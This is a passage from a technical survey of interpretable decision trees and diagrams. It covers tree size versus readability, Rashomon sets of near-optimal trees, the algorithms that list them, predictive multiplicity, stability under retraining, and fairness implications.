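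They prove that the saving in nodes has no upper limit. For example, a tree that separates the odd numbers from the even ones between 1 and 1,000 needs 999 splits with ordinary thresholds, one between each pair of neighbours. With curves it needs a single node, but that curve has to change sides 999 times, so counting it as one node doesn't make it easier to read.

On 26 real data sets, a greedy version of the method averaged 86.3 percent test accuracy, compared with 85.2 percent for CART. Upadhya and Cohen concede that a curve may take more effort to interpret than a threshold, and leave experiments with people to future work.

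Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, present the first method for finding optimal trees of this kind. It charges for what happens inside a node as well as for the node itself. The quantity to minimise is

(training errors) + Σ (λ + α × number of change-points in the node's curve),

where the sum runs over all the internal nodes and a change-point is a value at which the curve switches sides. The developer can also set a maximum number of change-points per node. With a maximum of one, the result is an ordinary tree. For the odd and even numbers, the one-node tree now costs λ + 999α, so a developer who gives α a substantial value can no longer hide the complexity in the curve.

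The curves improved accuracy only slightly once the search was thorough. On 24 data sets at depth 4, allowing three change-points per node instead of one raised average training accuracy from 87.3 to 87.9 percent, but a full tree could then have 45 change-points instead of 15. Average running time rose from about 4 to 23 minutes, and the share of runs with a proof of optimality fell from 97.5 to 82.5 percent. The proofs establish optimality only among at most 16 candidate thresholds per node, which the method obtains from a small CART tree.

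An objective like this is better than a plain count of nodes, but the developer still has to choose λ and α. Their ratio sets how many extra bends in a curve are assumed to be as hard to read as one extra node. Upadhya and Cohen treat both as settings to tune for accuracy, which can't show whether that assumption is right.

### Merged paths

In a decision diagram, two people can reach the same node by different paths. In van Dijk's example, the question about smoking applies to women of any age and to men aged 60 or under. A reader who starts at the root knows which group a patient belongs to, but one who starts at the smoking node has to trace the arrows back and work out what the two groups have in common.

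Here, neither group contains men over 60, which is a short answer. The odd-or-even rule also has a short answer, since each node stands for "an odd number so far" or "an even number so far". But the diagram doesn't include these descriptions, and a solver that merges branches to save nodes isn't designed to favor groups that people can describe. With eight features, the odd-or-even diagram has only 15 splits, yet 64 different paths lead into each of the two nodes in its last layer. The small number of nodes wouldn't help someone who had to discover the rule by listing those paths.

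Merging can also hide differences in accuracy. If a node's predictions are right for 90 percent of the women who reach it and 60 percent of the younger men, a single accuracy figure for the node would not show the gap. In a tree, the two groups would have separate leaves, each with its own figure. An auditor of a diagram should therefore ask for the error rate on each route into a shared node.

The fast answers that Barceló and colleagues found for trees extend to diagrams in which no path tests the same feature twice. The ordered diagrams of Hu and colleagues meet this condition. The program of Florio and colleagues doesn't require it, so one of its diagrams may contain a path that requires a patient to be both a smoker and a non-smoker. No patient can follow such a path, but a reader might still spend time on it.

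### Readable splits on unreadable features

A developer can also make a tree smaller by computing more complex features beforehand. If the eight records had an extra column for "exactly one of A and B is true", one split would classify them all correctly. That column has a clear meaning, so the smaller tree is an improvement. But "is the risk score at least 620?" is also one split, and if a neural network computes the score, the tree is as opaque as the network, even though "the score was below 620" would be a minimal sufficient reason for every refusal.

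Most cases lie between these extremes. The trees over learned concepts, for example, use features that have familiar names but come from an image network. Anyone comparing two trees by size should therefore first check that they use the same features. If either tree uses engineered columns, a fair comparison includes the formulas or models that produce them.

### Circuit size in neural networks

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same limit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the connections to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models of similar ability. But Gao and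 colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and it took them about a researcher-day per circuit to find out what three of the circuits did. One of these determines how to close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the model did make such mistakes when they tested it on long lists.

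## Many different trees that fit almost equally well

A certificate of optimality rules out better trees, but other trees may fit the training data exactly as well or only slightly worse. Three trees with four leaves classify all eight records correctly. The A-then-B and B-then-A trees classify everyone the same way. The third splits on A first, then on B where A is true and on C where A is false.

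No applicant in the records has B but neither A nor C. The two trees that use only A and B would classify a new applicant with this combination as positive, and the tree with C would classify the applicant as negative. A solver could return any of the three trees with a valid certificate.

The near-optimal set contains all trees whose objective lies within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use GOSDT's objective, Obj, which charges λ for each leaf. They include every tree T with

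Obj(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × (smallest possible value of Obj).

The set is also known as the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

Suppose the best tree for 1,000 records has four leaves and makes 200 errors, and λ is 0.01. Its objective is 0.24, so with ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.252. Other trees with four leaves qualify if they make at most 212 errors, and trees with five leaves qualify if they make at most 202. Twelve extra errors are 1.2 percentage points, about one standard error for an error rate of 20 percent measured on 1,000 records. Differences of this size could easily come from which records the developer happened to collect.

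Babbar and colleagues instead add a fixed amount to the optimum, which matters when the optimum is close to zero. For the eight records, the optimum is 0.04, and 5 percent of that is less than the penalty for one leaf, so only the three tied trees fall within a 5 percent margin.

### How TreeFARMS lists the whole set

TreeFARMS, an algorithm by Xin and colleagues, was the first to list every near-optimal sparse tree. Sparse trees are trained with a penalty on the number of leaves.

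TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT to find the optimal value, which sets the limit. It then repeats the search with a more lenient rule, dropping a partial tree only if no completion could stay within the limit. To check this, it assumes that the unfinished parts will make only the errors that no classifier can avoid, which arise when identical records have different labels. It also switches off two of GOSDT's shortcuts, which are safe when searching for one optimal tree but could discard near-optimal ones.

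For each possible split, the algorithm then pairs every left subtree with every right subtree that keeps the total within the limit. Storing each tree separately would take too much memory, so TreeFARMS groups subtrees with the same objective value. If 1,000 left subtrees share one value and 1,000 right subtrees share another, a single pair of groups represents a million trees. Ties are common because errors are counted in whole numbers.

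With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ near-optimal trees for the small Monk2 benchmark in 46 seconds. The search took 3 seconds on the COMPAS data on reoffending and 270 seconds on a survey about coupons for bars. With λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15 percent, the COMPAS set grew to 10¹² trees. Retraining ordinary methods many times is a poor substitute for this search. On Monk2, methods such as CART and random forests produced roughly 20,000 distinct trees, most of them outside the near-optimal set.

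### Counting functions instead of trees

These counts exaggerate the variety, because many trees in a set compute the same function. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, rewrote each tree as a minimal logical formula, which is the same for any two trees that always agree. They then counted the distinct formulas in near-optimal sets from TreeFARMS:

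| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Distinct functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

So only between a twelfth and a fifth of the trees were really different classifiers, but that still left dozens or thousands of them.

Finding the minimal formula can be slow for large trees. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a polynomial-time test for equivalence that compares each path in one tree with each path in the other. The trees are equivalent unless some record could follow a path to one class in the first tree and a path to a different class in the second.

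Trees that make the same predictions on complete data can still behave differently in practice. Suppose a patient needs treatment only if A and B are both true. If B is false and the result for A is missing, a tree that checks B first can still classify the patient, but a tree that checks A first can't get past its first split. The order also matters if one test costs far more than the other.

### Faster lists

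A user of TreeFARMS has to choose the tolerance in advance, and a high tolerance can produce billions of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, which avoids this by listing trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point. For each split, SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. If the best two on the left contribute 0.10 and 0.40 to the objective, and the best two on the right 0.10 and 0.32, the first three totals are 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50. SORTD computes each combination only when it is needed. In the paper's experiments, it was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

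Other methods do not guarantee a complete list. RESPLIT, which Babbar and colleagues developed from SPLIT, combines exact search with greedy completion. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes PRAXIS, which quickly completes a tree after each candidate split, using an improved version of LicketySPLIT. If the completed tree has an objective above the limit, PRAXIS discards the split. It can miss trees because a better completion might have met the limit, but it computes the exact objective of every tree it returns.

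The next table gives running times for trees of depth 5 or less, with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. A dash means the method ran out of memory (200 GB) or time (90 hours).

| Data set | Records | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.1 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 min | 11 min | 49 s | 0.8 s |
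| Bank | 45,211 | 97 | – | 30 min | 3 min | 2 s |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 43 min | 35 s |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min |

SORTD finished 22 of 24 data sets, while TreeFARMS finished only four. However, TreeFARMS was faster than SORTD on three of those four.

PRAXIS found on average more than 98 percent of the near-optimal trees on every data set where an exact list was available for comparison. RESPLIT was much less reliable. On Churn and an electricity data set, PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

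All these methods need binarised data. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact set for numerical features by adapting ConTree's rule for skipping neighbouring thresholds. With every threshold allowed, its exact method took 23 minutes on bicycle rental data, compared with 24 hours for SORTD. On the Adult income data it took about 39 hours, while a fast approximation took four minutes.

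They also show that using only a few thresholds can hide trees, important features and conflicting predictions. As they added thresholds, the important features usually appeared early, but the number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to settle. An auditor who counts conflicts on coarsely binarised data will therefore tend to find too few.

### How often the trees disagree about a person

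*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses integer programming to count the people who receive conflicting predictions from near-optimal classifiers, without listing the classifiers. A developer could do the same for trees by adding a constraint that reverses one person's prediction and solving again. If the new optimum is within the tolerance for near-optimal trees, at least one such tree reverses that prediction.

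For the new applicant with B but neither A nor C, the optimum stays at 0.04 whichever class the constraint requires, so the records do not determine the applicant's class. For an applicant who matches record 3, requiring "negative" raises the optimum to 0.28, because the tree then misclassifies records 3 and 4. The applicant can learn much more about how secure the decision is from this difference than from the certificate.

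In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement among all the models in a near-optimal set. For COMPAS, TreeFARMS listed over two million near-optimal trees, and 52 percent of people received conflicting predictions. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone for whom even one tree's prediction differs from the rest.

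Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose the conflict ratio, the share of trees that disagree with the majority about a person. It ranges from 0, when all trees agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Even this measure depends on whether one counts trees or the distinct functions they compute. Two of the three optimal trees for the eight records classify the new applicant as positive, which gives a conflict ratio of one third. But those two trees compute the same function, so counting functions gives one half.

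Accuracy limits how much two trees can disagree. With two classes, they disagree about a person only if exactly one tree is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two trees that are each 95 percent accurate disagree about at most 10 percent of people. On COMPAS, where good small trees misclassify about a third of people, two such trees could in principle disagree about two thirds of people.

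Frohnapfel and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation. It trains a few hundred trees with varied settings and resampled data, then keeps the accurate ones. With 500 trees, it found conflicts for 48 percent of people in the COMPAS data, close to the 52 percent from the full list. Resampling was essential. On artificial data with a region where the labels were random, 10,000 trees trained on the same sample missed much of the conflict, while 200 trees trained on resampled data came close to the true ratios.

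That experiment included every tree whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best tree's. A tree that is 68 percent accurate is hardly equivalent to one that is 78 percent accurate, so anyone who reports a conflict ratio should also report the tolerance.

### Redrawing the training records

Near-ties also make trees unstable, since a few new records can change which tree is best. If the new applicant turns out to be negative, the tree with C becomes the only optimal tree for the nine records, but if positive, the tree with C is no longer optimal and the trees that use only A and B still are.

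Xin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the optimum can move. If a developer removes a share k of the records, the tree that becomes optimal was already in the near-optimal set of the full data, provided that

ε ≥ 2k / (optimal objective on the full data).

Removing 1 percent of the records from a survey about restaurant coupons could change which tree was optimal, but trees that had done well usually still did. With an optimum of 0.24 and 1 percent of the records removed, the new optimal tree must have been within 8.3 percent of the old optimum.

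The structure of a tree can change far more than its objective. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, measure such changes by comparing the paths of two trees. For a numerical feature, the distance between two paths is

(difference in upper limits + difference in lower limits) / (2 × range of the feature).

If age runs from 0 to 100, a path for people under 40 and one for people under 50 are 0.05 apart. Ending in different classes adds to the distance between two paths. An integer program then matches the paths of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible. Its relaxation always has a whole-number solution, so the calculation is fast. The distance between the A-then-B and B-then-A trees is zero because their paths contain the same conditions in a different order.

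In one example, Bertsimas and Digalakis trained trees on half of the training records of patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, and later on all of them. With ordinary cross-validation, the tree shrank from depth 4 with five features to depth 2 with two. The distance between the two trees was 11.2 percent of the maximum possible for trees of depth 4. A doctor used to the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

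Their remedy is to train many trees on resampled versions of the early data and many more on resampled versions of the full data. For each later tree, they calculate its average distance from the early trees and its AUC on held-out records. The developer then discards any tree that another tree beats on one measure and at least matches on the other, and chooses from the rest. In the sarcoma example, the tree chosen this way kept the same features after retraining and only one threshold changed slightly, giving a distance of 0.18 percent.

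Across six medical data sets, choosing the most stable of these trees instead of the most accurate reduced the average distance by 38 percent. AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.76, or by 4.6 percent. That is a considerable loss for a diagnostic tool, but it is measured against the best tree in a large collection. On three of the six data sets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation. The most stable tree also had 22 percent fewer nodes than the most accurate one.

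Bertsimas and Digalakis grew these trees with CART, so the figures don't show how much proven optimal trees change. Citing earlier work, they report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) studies trees that predict the time until an event such as death. According to the paper, a global search can keep a useful split that doesn't look best in one sample, but it also has more ways to fit that sample's quirks. When the researchers added noise to the training data, optimal and greedy trees lost accuracy in similar ways.

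### An arbitrary reason for the decision

These results may suggest that a certificate of optimality makes a model look more settled than it is. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases where one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have granted. The lender can prove that its tree is optimal even though another optimal tree might have approved the same applicant.

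The reason given for a decision can be arbitrary even when every optimal tree gives the same decision. All three classify record 3 as positive. The trees that use only A and B do so because A is false and B is true, but the tree with C does so because A is false and C is true. Whether a letter explaining the decision to this applicant mentions B or C depends on which tree the solver happened to return.

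How serious this is depends on the data. Xin and colleagues calculated how important each feature is to every near-optimal tree. In the survey about bars, how often people go to bars mattered most in all of these trees, so an explanation based on it would not be arbitrary. On COMPAS, features about prior offences were very important to some trees but not necessarily to others, perhaps because "more than two priors" and "more than three priors" can replace each other.

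Arslan and colleagues redrew the training data 20 times for each of 29 data sets and ranked features by how much the objective worsened without them. They compared the ranking from the single best tree with that from the best 10,000 trees. The top five features largely matched on 19 data sets, but the full rankings were similar on only five. When the best 100 trees were used instead of one, these numbers rose to 26 and 17. An explanation based on one optimal tree may therefore identify the main features correctly but get their order wrong.

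Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflicting predictions also matter under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about accuracy for "specific persons". They recommend that providers supply a tool for calculating conflict ratios, and that a person review cases where the ratio is high. They acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of the organisations that use such systems. The Act also leaves open how to choose the "specific persons", and the instructions for use need to include accuracy for them only "when appropriate".

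### A choice for experts

Xin, Rudin and colleagues see the same sets as an opportunity, because a doctor can reject a tree that contradicts medical knowledge and pick another that is almost as accurate. Heile and colleagues add that experts often cannot write down all their requirements in advance. Once a computer has listed the set, it can check the trees against any new requirement without training again.

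Arslan and colleagues studied fairness by listing the ten million most accurate trees for several data sets and comparing how often each tree approved deserving members of two groups. A developer can use the results to find the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

But the set may not contain a fair tree. For the eight records, any tree with equal approval rates for people with and without C makes at least two errors. The best such tree has an objective of 0.28, seven times the optimum, so a set with a tolerance of 5 or even 100 percent would not include it. A developer who needs a fixed fairness limit should write it into the program. A set is more useful for preferences that people recognise only when they see an example.

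Nobody can read two million trees, so experts need filters, and whoever designs the filters influences the result. These studies show that there are many near-optimal trees, but they don't show that experts choose well among them. A lender with bad intentions could pick the near-optimal tree that refuses the most people from a particular neighbourhood and truthfully call it almost optimal. A developer can make this harder by publishing the rule for choosing among the trees before looking at them. The test data also need to be kept out of the choice, because if a developer compares thousands of trees on the same test records, the best score will probably be partly due to luck.

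### The same problem in black boxes

Black-box models can also have many alternatives that fit almost equally well. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), Breiman reported the effect in linear regression and small neural networks as well as in decision trees. Training a neural network from a different random starting point may be enough to change its predictions for some people, but the developer usually sees only the one model that training produces.

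Exact methods can count the trees that fit almost equally well. For small trees, a solver can prove that no tree within 3 percent of the optimum would have decided a given case differently. For a complex black box, a developer can retrain the model many times and look for conflicting decisions, as *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) does, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

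A single tree can still be less stable than a black box such as a random forest, which averages many trees partly to reduce instability. In Bertsimas and Digalakis's experiments, the forest's feature rankings varied less than those of single trees. Someone who cares only about consistent predictions may prefer the forest, although its decisions are harder to check.

*Rashomon Capacity* also warns that an arbitrary choice does more harm when a few companies dominate a sector, because the same people may then be shut out everywhere. A certificate of optimality does not prevent this. If every lender ran the same solver on the same credit data, all could refuse the same applicant because of how the solver broke one tie.
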